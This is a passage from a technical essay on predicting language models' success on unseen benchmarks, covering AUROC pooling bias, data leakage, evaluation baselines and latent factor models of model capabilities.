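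When the 200 predictions are pooled, the two averages have swapped places, so the 6,300 pairs that were in the right order before are now in the wrong order, and the 300 that were in the wrong order are now in the right one. The ties are unchanged. The pooled AUROC falls from 0.8125 to 0.1875, while the AUROC within each benchmark is still 0.5. The Brier score is 0.45 for reading and 0.57 for logic. The overall score of 0.51 is more than twice the 0.24 that results from predicting 0.6 for every item.

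The reversal happens because removing an easy benchmark lowers the average of the rest, and removing a hard one raises it. Adding benchmarks makes the shift smaller but doesn't remove the reversal. With ten benchmarks like the reading one and ten like the logic one, the predictions would be 0.584 for the easy benchmarks and 0.616 for the hard ones. The Brier score would be 0.25, hardly worse than for a constant prediction of 0.6. But the AUROC would still be 0.1875, because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

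This order arises only because the test compares the outputs of predictors trained on different training sets. In real use there would be one training set, so every item from any new benchmark would get the same probability and the AUROC would be 0.5.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) describe the same effect in tests that hold out one item at a time, in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. With 50 successes and 50 failures, removing a success leaves a training average of 49/99, and removing a failure leaves 50/99. A predictor that always gives the training average therefore ranks every failure above every success, so its AUROC is 0.

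Austin and colleagues also fitted standard methods to random data, for which a fair test would give 0.5 on average. Logistic regression averaged 0.23, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, averaged 0.48. They attribute the difference to logistic regression's predictions staying closer to the training average.

The bias weakened when Austin and colleagues held out more items at once, because a large random sample has nearly the same success rate as the rest of the data. Whole benchmarks are not random samples, so their success rates can differ widely even when they contain many items. The bias could therefore be stronger when whole benchmarks are held out, a case their paper does not cover.

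Their remedy is to discard training items until every training set has the same success rate. When each fold tests a single item, this removes one training item per fold. In the two-benchmark example, bringing both training sets to 50% would mean discarding 40 of the 100 logic items and 80 of the 100 reading items. It is easier to calculate the AUROC separately within each held-out benchmark and average the results, because predictions from different training sets are then never compared. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) confirms that averaging over folds removes the pooling bias, but reports that the estimates vary a lot on small datasets. The AUROC is also undefined for any fold that lacks either a success or a failure.

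This bias might help explain a strange result in the demand-level study. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues tested a random forest assessor that used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the words in a question) instead of demand ratings. On held-out benchmarks its average AUROC was 0.480, and for LLaMA-3.1-405B it was 0.389. If the embeddings held little useful information about unfamiliar benchmarks, the forest's predictions would have stayed near the training averages, and pooling them would have reversed the order.

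That explanation works only if Zhou and colleagues pooled their held-out predictions, and their methods section doesn't say whether they did. They did pool predictions for the in-distribution calibration plots, where the GPT-4o bin counts, given in the supplement to the *Nature* version, add up to all 16,108 items. They may have handled the held-out benchmarks differently.

A simpler explanation is that the forest may have learned links between words and success that are reversed in new benchmarks, for example if questions full of numbers were easy in the training data but hard in the test. AUROCs within each benchmark would help to distinguish the two explanations. They should be around 0.5 or higher if pooling is the cause, whereas reversed links could bring them below 0.5.

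### Leakage while preparing the data

*Leakage* is any route by which information about the test data reaches the predictor or its design. In low-dimensional work, it happens when an analyst extracts the factors from a table that still includes the column to be predicted. Suppose scores on a chess test and a poetry test are unrelated and vary equally. The average of the two has a correlation of 0.71 with the poetry scores because it contains them. An analyst who "predicted" poetry scores from this average would report an R squared of 0.5, even though chess scores can't predict poetry scores. Each column contributes less in a table with many columns, but the problem is the same. The analyst should leave the target column out when extracting factors, and then fit the target's weights on those factors using other systems' scores.

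Choosing features can also leak information into the test. Zhou and colleagues tested a reduced assessor that used only six dimensions, chosen because they were important in assessors trained on items from all the benchmarks. The benchmarks they later held out had therefore already influenced the choice. They warn that features selected on one set of benchmarks or models are likely to be a poor choice for others. Selecting the features again within each fold, using only that fold's training data, prevents this leak.

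The same goes for technical settings. Zhou and colleagues used the in-distribution data to choose the minimum number of items a tree needs before it can split them further. They chose from only three values (2, 50 and 200), so any leak is probably small.

A split can put closely related systems in both the training data and the test. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, for instance, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further to imitate its larger R1 model. An analyst who sorts systems by developer would put it in a different family from the original Qwen model. Leaderboards such as the one Zhu analysed also list the same model at several reasoning settings, so a random split of the rows can put one model in both sets.

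I know of no clean measurement of what such copies add; the nearest evidence comes from BIG-bench.

Ye and colleagues found that three variants of one model line, BIG-G, were easier to predict than the other families, and attributed this to the variants' similar pre-training. When the predictor could learn from other families' records as well as a family's own, its predictions also improved more for two of the variants than for GPT-3.

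Benchmark questions can also get into the training data of the models being tested, which evaluators call contamination. Kearns notes that a model can then reach unrealistic scores by memorising the data. The battery includes SAT and LSAT questions, and past papers for both exams are easy to find online.

Unlike the other routes, contamination changes the outcomes without giving the predictor any information. If System A has memorised a level-4 logic puzzle, it will solve it despite a logic ability of 2, and a sensible prediction of failure will count as an error. But if A has memorised parts of every public benchmark, the predictor will learn that A often solves hard items. Its predictions will then look accurate on held-out public benchmarks but be too optimistic for the insurer's claims, which nobody has published. Zhou and colleagues include an atypicality scale, which rates how unlikely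 an item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. This can help, but the ratings are a language model's estimates and don't come from searching the training data.

Information can also leak through the rating scheme if its designers write the scales with the test benchmarks in mind. Zhou and colleagues revised their rubrics over several rounds of trials with human and AI annotators, and settled them before running the experiments. They also adapted the cognitive scales from an earlier taxonomy, which left less room for tailoring. But they added features for known quirks of benchmarks, such as multiple-choice formats and items that bundle many small questions. The people who designed the assessor's inputs were therefore familiar with the general type of each held-out benchmark, even though the assessor wasn't trained on it. Benchmarks published after the rubrics were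 final would make a fairer test.

### GPT-4o as annotator, filter and test subject

The demand-level study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help build and grade the test, and also included it among the 15 systems tested. GPT-4o rated the demands of every item. It also judged the quality of the 21,996 items in the original pool, and Zhou and colleagues removed the 16% to which it gave the lowest mark for accuracy of the official answer, objectivity or clarity. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded the systems' answers. The researchers dropped about 12% of the remaining items because the two graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's own answers were right. In the in-distribution test, GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 systems, with an AUROC of 0.882.

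These roles could be connected to that result in several ways. The annotation prompt told GPT-4o to reason step by step before rating each item. If an item confused it, GPT-4o might have rated the item as more demanding and also failed to solve it. The ratings would then contain information about GPT-4o's failures that they lacked for other systems.

The quality filter may have removed some of GPT-4o's failures, because GPT-4o may sometimes have been wrong when it marked an official answer as incorrect. A human reviewer checked 50 of these cases, agreed with GPT-4o in 32%, disagreed in 6% and was uncertain about the other 62%.

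The filter based on grading removed doubtful grades for GPT-4o in particular, and wrong grades lower AUROC. If a predictor separates 100 successes from 100 failures perfectly but the grader mislabels five of each, the measured AUROC falls from 1 to 0.95. A system with cleaner grades will therefore look more predictable.

None of this shows that the roles caused GPT-4o's result, and there is some evidence against a large effect. LLaMA-3.1-405B had none of these roles and a similar success rate, yet its AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.870. GPT-4o was also the most predictable system for the two assessors that used the question text instead of demand ratings. Its role as annotator can't explain that, but the filters could, because all three assessors used the filtered items.

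In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues also try DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.1-8B as annotators, which helps check the first of these roles. To check the filters, one could base them on another system's answers and see whether GPT-4o is still the most predictable.

### A checklist for a clean split

- Decide what the result should support, and keep back the matching unit: items, tasks, benchmarks, systems, families or release dates.
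- Keep relatives on the same side of the split. This includes questions about one passage, benchmarks from one source, and all versions and settings of one base model.
- Split the data before extracting factors, selecting features or tuning settings, and repeat those steps within each fold.
- Report AUROC within each held-out benchmark, and state whether any other score pools predictions from different folds.
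- Use models from outside the test to rate, filter and grade the items.
- Settle the rubrics first, then include some benchmarks that are newer than both the rubrics and the systems' training data.

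## Which simple predictors must a capability representation beat?

Even on a clean split, an AUROC of 0.75 on an unseen benchmark means little if question length alone gives 0.74. Researchers therefore compare a proposed predictor with *baselines*, simpler predictors that it must beat to justify its extra structure. Each baseline uses different, easily obtained information, so beating each one supports a different claim.

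| Baseline | What a predictor shows by beating it | Available for an unseen benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| The system's overall average | It has some information about the items | Yes, but often badly calibrated |
| The system's average on each benchmark | It can tell items in the same benchmark apart | No |
| The system's average plus each item's difficulty for other systems | It captures strengths and weaknesses particular to the system | Only if other systems have answered the items |
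| Item length and answer format | It uses more than surface features | Yes |
| One overall difficulty rating | Several ratings predict better than one | Yes |
| Text embeddings | It uses more than topic and wording | Yes |
| A fine-tuned language model | It has information that the model did not learn from the text | Yes |
| The system's stated confidence | It predicts better than the system's own forecast | Yes, after asking the system |

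The overall average is the easiest predictor to beat. It gives every item the same probability of success, so its AUROC for a single system is 0.5. Zhou and colleagues call it the natural baseline in AI evaluation practice, and all their assessors beat it on a random split.

Benchmark averages are a much harder baseline to beat. In the earlier example, they predicted System A's results with an AUROC of 0.81, even though every item in a benchmark got the same prediction. Zhou and colleagues do not report this baseline, but anyone with their item-level results could calculate it from the averages of the 20 benchmarks or the 63 tasks. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much of the demand-based assessor's AUROC of 0.84 on a random split comes from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones.

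*Beyond Context Length* (2026) predicts four language models' scores on 6,550 questions about long documents, using three properties of each question (scope, dispersion and depth) along with its length, its task and the model answering it. The full predictor's log loss was 6.38% lower than that of a constant prediction, but a predictor using only the task, model and length already gave a 5.83% reduction. Adding the three properties reduced that simpler predictor's loss by only 0.58%.

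Every task appeared in the training data, so this was an in-distribution test. The three properties might be more useful on a new task, which has no task average.

### Difficulty without a record of answers

When a system is new but other systems have already been tested on the items, each item's difficulty for those systems is a strong baseline. The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, subtracts the item's difficulty from the new system's general ability and converts the difference into a probability of success with the logistic function introduced earlier.

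Because this model puts the items in the same order for every system, it can't reproduce reversals like the one between Systems A and B. A profile of several abilities could improve on it if such reversals are common, but if they are rare, one ability per system may be enough.

Nobody has answered the items of a truly new benchmark, so their difficulties are unknown. Zhou and colleagues give this as a reason why ordinary item response theory can't predict success on them. They also describe an exception, the *linear logistic test model*, which calculates an item's difficulty, *b*, from its demands:

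$$b_i = \sum_k \eta_k d_{ik}$$

Each *d* is the item's level on one demand, and each *η* is a weight that applies to all systems. The model gives each system only one ability, so comparing it with a full demand-based assessor would help show whether the systems have different profiles or differ only in overall strength.

Zhou and colleagues discuss this model but don't report running it on their battery. They do test a "universal" assessor, a random forest trained on results from all 15 systems, with each result labelled by system. The assessor isn't a substitute for the model because it can learn a different pattern of strengths for each system.

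Length and answer format can also be measured without a record of answers. An assessor that Zhou and colleagues tested using only unguessability, atypicality and volume (how long an item takes to read and complete) reaches an average AUROC of 0.742 on a random split. A language model rated atypicality and volume, so an even simpler baseline would count the words and the answer options instead.

### How fair were the text baselines?

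The original preprint compares the demand-based assessor with two that use the question's text. One averages the GloVe embeddings of the words in each question. GloVe embeddings, released in 2014, reflect which words tend to appear together. Averaging discards word order, so "if it rains, the match stops" and "if the match stops, it rains" get the same representation. The average can still indicate a question's subject, and therefore which familiar benchmark it may come from.

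Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of random forest on the GloVe vectors as on the demand ratings and tuned both over the same three settings, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But the demand-based assessor's inputs included unguessability, while the GloVe assessor's information about the number of options came only from an average of word vectors. Adding unguessability and a word count to the GloVe inputs would have made a better baseline.

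Newer embeddings might not have helped much. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of representing text: two older kinds of word vectors, counts of short word sequences, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. It combines each with three classifiers and 41 language models, giving 492 model-assessor pairs. The assessors train on some of the dataset's 11,383 MMLU-Pro questions and predict success on the rest.

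Most pairs did about as well as random guessing or always predicting the model's average. Only a few were clearly better, with AUROCs near 0.7, and none of the four representations consistently beat the others. Yet the averaged GloVe vectors reached 0.805 on a random split of Zhou and colleagues' mixed battery. The two studies cover different systems and use different classifiers, but the contrast suggests embeddings did well on the battery largely because they indicate which benchmark a question came from.

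Pacchiardi and colleagues also measure how much work a user could safely give to a model. The user accepts the items the model is predicted most likely to get right, taking as many as possible while keeping accuracy on them above a target. The most accurate model was 75% accurate overall. With a target of 80%, a user of the best pairs of model and predictor could accept a good share of the items, but the share fell sharply at 90% and was close to zero above 95%.

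Benchmark averages can also do well on this measure. With a target of 90%, the insurer in the earlier example could keep half the work by accepting every reading item and rejecting every logic item, even though it couldn't judge any item individually.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested the same assessors out of distribution on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 difficult questions from BIG-bench. The shares of acceptable items were lower, and different pairs of model and assessor performed best. These differences may be partly due to the choice of models, because the dataset had no BIG-Bench Hard results for its three versions of GPT-4o.

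The other text baseline in the demand-level study is stronger. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B to predict success from the question text. Unlike averaged word vectors, it can use word order and the relations between sentences. It matched the demand-based assessor's AUROC on a random split, but its probabilities were less well calibrated. Recalibrating them might have reduced this difference without changing the AUROC.

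Training took about 300 hours on a GPU for each system, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the demand-based assessor. The four seconds don't include generating 289,944 demand ratings with GPT-4o, but those ratings can be reused for every later system.

The comparison is also uneven because the demand-based assessor uses GPT-4o's step-by-step reading of every question, while the fine-tuned LLaMA, a much weaker model, has only its own reading. If the demand ratings predict better, the advantage could therefore come from GPT-4o's better reading as well as from the scales.

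The *Nature* supplement allows a fairer comparison, because Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of the same small model that was fine-tuned. With those ratings, the demand-based assessor had a lower average AUROC than the fine-tuned LLaMA on a random split (0.803 against 0.840) and on held-out tasks (0.764 against 0.788), but a higher one on held-out benchmarks (0.714 against 0.692). With GPT-4o's ratings, the assessor scored 0.747 on held-out benchmarks, so switching to the small model's ratings removes more than half of its lead there.

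This supports the claim that demand ratings transfer better to new benchmarks, but the remaining lead is small for a test on 20 benchmarks. It would also help to ask GPT-4o directly how likely each system is to solve each item, after showing it some of that system's past results. This baseline would use the same strong model to read the items, but without demand scales.

### What the *Nature* version added

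The 2026 version adds baselines that GPT-4o also rated, which removes the difference in reading ability. In the first, GPT-4o gave its own rating of each question's difficulty, from 1 to 5. Another used a written rubric for general difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also tried two existing classifications. Bloom's taxonomy, used in education, sorts learning goals into six levels, from knowledge to evaluation. Miller and Tang's scheme covers six uses of language models, such as summarising and finding information. Two more baselines each combined one classification with the first baseline's difficulty rating.

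The simple difficulty rating is the most useful of these additions, because comparing against it shows whether 18 scales predict better than one. Its average AUROC on a random split was 0.729, well below that of the full set of demands.

A five-point rating produces many ties, but ties alone probably don't explain the gap. Suppose a finely graded rating has an AUROC of 0.80, with bell-shaped scores for successes and failures. Rounding it to five equally common levels would lower the AUROC only to about 0.79. If GPT-4o mostly used two of the levels, the AUROC would fall to about 0.72. A rating from 0 to 100 would largely avoid this loss.

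The new version still leaves out benchmark averages, the linear logistic test model, modern text embeddings and the systems' own confidence.

### Asking the system itself

A system's confidence is a natural baseline for an unseen benchmark, because it needs no earlier results from similar items. Zhou and colleagues argue that external assessors do better, citing earlier work on BIG-bench tasks, but they didn't test this on their own battery.

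*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tests such forecasts on 1,140 Python programming tasks. The researchers asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each task, and separately had them attempt it. They excluded reasoning models whose reasoning they could not turn off, because such a model might solve the task in its hidden reasoning before giving the forecast.

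Every model overestimated its success rate. Most Claude models had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models, although only the Claude family's AUROCs trended higher.

These overconfident forecasts can still be useful, because they can rank the tasks well and a user could correct the percentages with a few past results. A fair comparison would therefore recalibrate them before calculating their Brier score.

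Researchers should also test whether a new predictor adds anything to the baseline, since two predictors with similar scores may contain different information. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) does this for models' ratings of themselves, including their confidence and the effort a question requires. For each model, it fits one regression using only the lengths of the prompt and the response, then adds a self-rating and measures the improvement. All the self-ratings still helped to predict success. On the harder questions, confidence had the largest coefficients, followed closely by effort. (The length of the response is a generous control, since nobody knows it before the model answers.)

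A model's activations may also contain information that doesn't appear in its output. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's activations from before it begins to answer. Probes require access to these activations, which companies rarely give for commercial models.

The study also separates a model's expected success rate over repeated attempts from the outcome of one attempt. If a model solves a question 60% of the time, the outcome of one attempt is uncertain even when that rate is known exactly. A baseline and the predictor it is compared with should therefore both predict the same target, either the success rate or the single outcome.

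### When a new system can answer a few questions

If we can run a new system on a small part of an existing benchmark, the simplest way to predict its full score is to average its results on a random sample of questions. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this baseline against ten more elaborate methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models.

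The methods could use every answer from the "source" models but at most 50 answers from each "target" model. In one test, the researchers split the models at random, with three quarters as sources. In the other, the sources were the weakest half and the targets were the strongest 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Targets similar to sources | Targets stronger than sources |
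|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item response theory with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected sample average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On models similar to those it was fitted on, a simple regression from the 50 answers to the full score cut the error by more than a third. On stronger models, its error was almost three times that of the plain average, because the relation it had learned between sampled answers and full scores among weak models did not hold for strong ones. Principal component analysis, the usual tool for low-dimensional representations, had the same problem.

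Only augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) still beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It predicts the target's success on each item from the source models' answers, but uses those predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{s}_{\text{sample}} + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\left(\hat{s}_{\text{rest}}-\hat{s}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

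Here *n* of the benchmark's *N* items are in the sample, *s̄* is the target's observed average and each *ŝ* is an average prediction. Suppose a model solves 80% of 50 sampled items from a benchmark of 1,000. If the predicted averages are 74% for the sample and 70% for the rest, the sample was probably slightly easier than the rest, and the estimate drops to 76.2%. If all the predictions are too low by the same amount, the estimate doesn't change, because the error cancels in the subtraction.

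For stronger models, AIPW's advantage over the plain average fell from 12.6% with 50 answers to 2.3% with 200. A random sample of twice the size beat every other method for these models, with an error of 3.1 points from 100 random answers compared with 4.0 from AIPW with 50. Zhang and colleagues write that the same holds even for similar models, but their averages don't support that. The best method gave an error of 2.7 points with 50 answers, while 100 random answers gave 3.3.

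These methods predict a system's results on the rest of a benchmark it has already begun, so they don't test predictions for an unseen benchmark. They are still useful for comparing how much testing each approach needs. A low-dimensional prediction usually requires the system's full scores on several other benchmarks, which can take thousands of answers. If the target benchmark is cheap to run, testing the system on 50 random questions from it may be the better choice.

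## How well do a few general factors predict unseen scores?

Running a system on 50 random questions from a benchmark is an easy way to estimate its score. A low-dimensional representation is meant to predict the score without running the system on that benchmark, based on the system's results on other benchmarks and other systems' results on this one.

### From a table of scores to a forecast

In this invented example, three systems have taken a reading benchmark, a maths benchmark and a new test made from the insurer's claims. A fourth has taken only the first two. Scores are percentages.

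| | Reading | Maths | Factor score | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 60 | 30 | −1 | 12 |
| Middling system | 70 | 50 | 0 | 27 |
| Strong system | 80 | 70 | 1 | 50 |
| New system | 78 | 56 | 0.4 | ? |

Reading rises by 10 points and maths by 20 from each of the three systems to the next, so one number per system, the *factor score*, is enough to reproduce both columns exactly. The 10 and the 20 are the *loadings*, written *w* in the earlier formula for low-dimensional representations.

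The new system is 8 points above the average in reading and 6 above it in maths, and no single factor score gives both. Principal component analysis uses the factor score that minimises the total squared error, which is (10 × 8 + 20 × 6) / (10² + 20²) = 0.4. This predicts 74 in reading, which is 4 points too low, and 58 in maths, which is 2 points too high.

The last step predicts the claims score from the factor score. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so analysts usually fit a straight line to the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and convert back with the logistic function. The three claims scores have log-odds of about −2, −1 and 0, so the line is −1 + *z*, where *z* is the factor score. For the new system, this gives log-odds of −0.6, or a forecast score of 35%. The choice between this logistic link and a straight line fitted to the percentages matters most for systems far outside the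 fitted range. At a factor score of 4, the logistic link forecasts 95%, while the straight line forecasts an impossible 106%.

A *latent factor model* adds an error term to the same formula:

$$y_{sj} = b_j + w_{j1}z_{s1} + \dots + w_{jk}z_{sk} + e_{sj}$$

Factor analysis gives each benchmark its own error variance to cover anything that affects only that benchmark's scores, such as an odd answer format. Principal component analysis has no such term, which, as Kearns points out, amounts to assuming that benchmarks share all the variation in their scores. Quirks of single benchmarks therefore end up in the capability estimates.

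Suppose typical errors are 5 points in reading and 20 in maths. A factor model gives reading more influence because it weights each benchmark by its loading divided by its error variance (0.4 for reading and 0.05 for maths). The new system's factor score becomes (0.4 × 8 + 0.05 × 6) / (0.4 × 10 + 0.05 × 20) = 0.7, and the claims forecast rises from 35% to 43%. With dozens of benchmarks, the errors tend to average out, and the two methods usually give similar forecasts.

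### One, two or three parameters per item

Item response theory applies the same idea to single items. Its usual formula for the chance that a system with ability θ solves item *i* is

$$P_i(\theta) = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

The one-parameter model is the Rasch model described earlier. It estimates only a difficulty, *b*, for each item and fixes *a* at 1 and *c* at 0. The two-parameter model also estimates *a*, the item's *discrimination*, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a system's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, its chance of success is 62% when *a* is 0.5, 73% when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2. The three-parameter model adds *c*, the success rate from guessing, such as 0.25 for a question with four options.

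With the second parameter, two items can have the same difficulty but different discriminations, so one can be easier for a strong system and the other easier for a weak system. But as long as discriminations are positive, a system with more ability has a better chance on every item, so the two-parameter model still can't reproduce the reversal between Systems A and B. Reproducing it takes at least two abilities per system, each with its own discrimination for every item.

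Many studies apply the same curve to whole benchmarks. Kearns shows that the curve is exact for a benchmark if all its items are equally difficult. If difficulties vary, the benchmark's curve is flatter than the curves of its items.

### Why did early studies find different numbers of factors?

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance in scores, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning.

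*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used 591 models and 12 tests. It found one general factor and a narrower one combining knowledge with reading and writing. According to Kearns, the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

The choice of systems could explain much of the difference. Benchmarks correlate more strongly when the systems tested vary more in overall strength. Suppose two benchmarks each depend equally on overall strength and on an unrelated factor specific to that benchmark, so that their correlation is 0.5. In a sample where overall strength varies twice as widely, the same two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8. The average correlation between tests was 0.56 in the first study and 0.73 in the second.

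A few unusual systems can also produce a factor. On Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor, the two largest InstructGPT models scored 3.6 and 3.1, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. They were also the largest models in the sample with *instruction tuning*, extra training to follow users' requests. Across the sample, instruction tuning correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50), so a mix of tuned and untuned models helps to separate these two factors.

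The tests differed too. The language modelling factor depends mainly on four tests of that ability, whereas Ilić and Gignac chose tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The two results are closer than the numbers of factors suggest, because the three factors correlate with each other at between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could be a weak general factor above them.

The three-factor solution is also shaky because it rests on 29 models. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that it fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, although a second, Bayesian method gave similar groups of tasks. Neither result shows how well the factors would predict a benchmark left out of the analysis.

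### Forecasting strong systems from weak ones

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used factors for prediction in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks and extracted three principal components. Together these explained about 97% of the variance, with the first alone accounting for nearly 80%.

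The 97% measures fit. Ruan and colleagues tested prediction in separate tests. They used a logistic curve to relate the components to a new target, fitted the curve on weaker systems, then forecast the scores of stronger ones.

| Target | Systems held back |
|---|---|
| Unscrambling words; questions in Persian | 30 models trained with more computation than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² operations) |
| Three-digit subtraction; two-digit multiplication | Models above a quarter of that limit |
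| AgentBench and AgentBoard, two tests of AI agents | The top 10% of systems on each |
| GSM8K with different ways of prompting | The same 30 models as in the first row |

The first four targets are tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, because small models score near zero and larger ones suddenly succeed. For arithmetic, Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to derive the components, since its school maths problems would have made the forecast too easy. They also fitted the components on the weaker systems only, which avoids one of the leaks described earlier.

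Ruan and colleagues used the components to predict the scores of the held-back systems, and compared the results with predictions from two baselines, the number of parameters and the amount of training computation. They measured mean squared error, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions from the components had clearly lower error on the four emergent tasks. The researchers then varied the share of systems held back from 60% to 5%, choosing them either by training computation or by accuracy. In seven of eight comparisons, predictions from three components had much lower error than the baselines over that whole range.

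The formulas they published allow anyone to repeat a forecast. For two-digit multiplication, the log-odds of success are

1.62 MMLU + 1.95 ARC-C + 0.55 HellaSwag − 0.63 Winogrande + 0.14 TruthfulQA + 6.80 XWinograd + 6.52 HumanEval − 8.00

where each name stands for a system's score on that benchmark, from 0 to 1. With the scores of Llama-2-70B, one of the held-back models, the sum is 2.01, which means a forecast of 88%. For Llama-2-7B, also held back here, it is −0.27, or 43%. Nearly half of the gap between these two sums comes from HumanEval, a test of programming. The largest weight belongs to XWinograd, a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to, which has no obvious connection with multiplication. The weights are useful for forecasting, but it would be unwise to read them as a list of what multiplication requires.

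The most convincing test used models created after the formulas were fixed. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 new models, including Llama-3.1-405B. They report accurate forecasts on the emergent tasks. On GSM8K with plain prompting, the forecasts were somewhat off but still better than forecasts based on training compute.

Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because three gave the best forecasts in most of their experiments, so the held-back scores in the original tests slightly influenced the design. Scores from new models couldn't have influenced it, so they provide a fairer test.

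The agent results are weaker evidence. The pool contained 27 systems, so holding back a tenth left at most three to test the forecasts on, including GPT-4 on both benchmarks. When Ruan and colleagues held back a fifth of the systems on AgentBench instead, the forecasts followed the trend but were too low. Training computation alone also predicted a combined score on BIG-Bench Hard reasonably well, possibly because averaging over many tasks smooths out the differences between systems.

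### Holding out the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard

Kearns compared principal components with an alternative on a much larger sample of 4,395 models, scored on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. In the alternative, which Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, a system's size helps determine its latent factors, and those factors determine its scores, with an error term for each subtask.

Kearns held out one subtask at a time and extracted five factors, or five principal components, from the other 18. Kearns then fitted their link to the held-out subtask on the 80% of systems with the lowest scores on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. A third predictor used only the number of parameters. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over the subtasks. Kearns calculated them on log-odds-like transformed scores, so they aren't in percentage points.

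| Predictor | Bottom 80% (used for fitting) | Top 20% (test) | Test, without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors informed by size | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 | 2.35 |

Both sets of capability estimates predicted scores much better than model size did. The difference between the two sets is much less certain. The factors had lower test errors on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and 70% of the total gap comes from one subtask, temporal sequences, on which all three predictors did badly. Kearns reports that the difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.64).

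That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples, although both come from the same subtasks. Pairing the errors by subtask makes the test more sensitive and gives a *p* of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. Kearns concludes that the structured model generalises better, but these numbers don't support so strong a claim.

Even a clear win would have been hard to interpret, because the two methods differ in three ways. The structured model uses each system's size, accounts for measurement error, and extracts its factors from transformed scores, while the principal components come from raw scores. A held-out test of latent factors without size would have helped separate these effects.

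Kearns's choice of test systems also makes the task harder than a real forecast. Some systems are in the top 20% on a subtask because they are generally capable, and others because they happened to do unusually well on that subtask. No model fitted to the remaining systems can predict the second kind of success, so the forecasts tend to be too low. Holding back the systems with the best average on the other 18 subtasks would avoid this problem and match what a forecaster knows.

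### Is the first factor just model size?

Kearns claims that the general factor in such studies is a proxy for model size that can emerge from the scores even if the analyst leaves size out. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 subtasks, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance and was related to the logarithm of the parameter count, with an R squared of 0.47. In the structured model, the largest two factors explained 41% and 36%. Kearns takes this as a sign that including size shows that the dominant factor is a proxy for it.

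But Kearns also fitted a version that used transformed scores and left size out. Its largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, almost exactly as in the version with size. So changing the scale of the scores was enough to split the dominant factor, even without including size. One plausible reason is that a straight-line model has to treat easy subtasks, where strong systems all score near the maximum, the same way as hard ones.

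Other results in the thesis also suggest that the general factor reflects more than model size. Size explains less than half of the factor's variance (R squared = 0.47). Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between subtasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. The correlation would have fallen to nearly zero if size were the only thing the subtasks had in common. The first dimension's share of variance fell from about 62% to 49%, so a strong general factor remained. Size alone also predicted the held-out subtasks far worse than the principal components did.

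Model families differ in how much capability they get from the same training computation. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, OPT-66B, with 66 billion parameters, scores 27% on MMLU, a four-option test on which guessing gives 25%. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scores 58%. The two models also differ in the amount and kind of their training data. Within a single family, where the training recipe stays much the same, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component closely follows the logarithm of training computation, with an R squared above 0.9.

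The other early studies also found a partial relationship with model size. Size explained about a quarter of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, by Kearns's account, and about half of the variance in Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor. This evidence fits a general factor that reflects everything that makes a system better on many tasks, with size as one large contribution. It doesn't show that the factor is a single ability inside the system, because a bigger training budget can improve many separate skills at once, which would make their scores rise together.

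### Skills that grow at different rates

If skills respond differently to size and data, a single scaling curve will miss part of the pattern. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted a statistical model in which each skill has its own curve:

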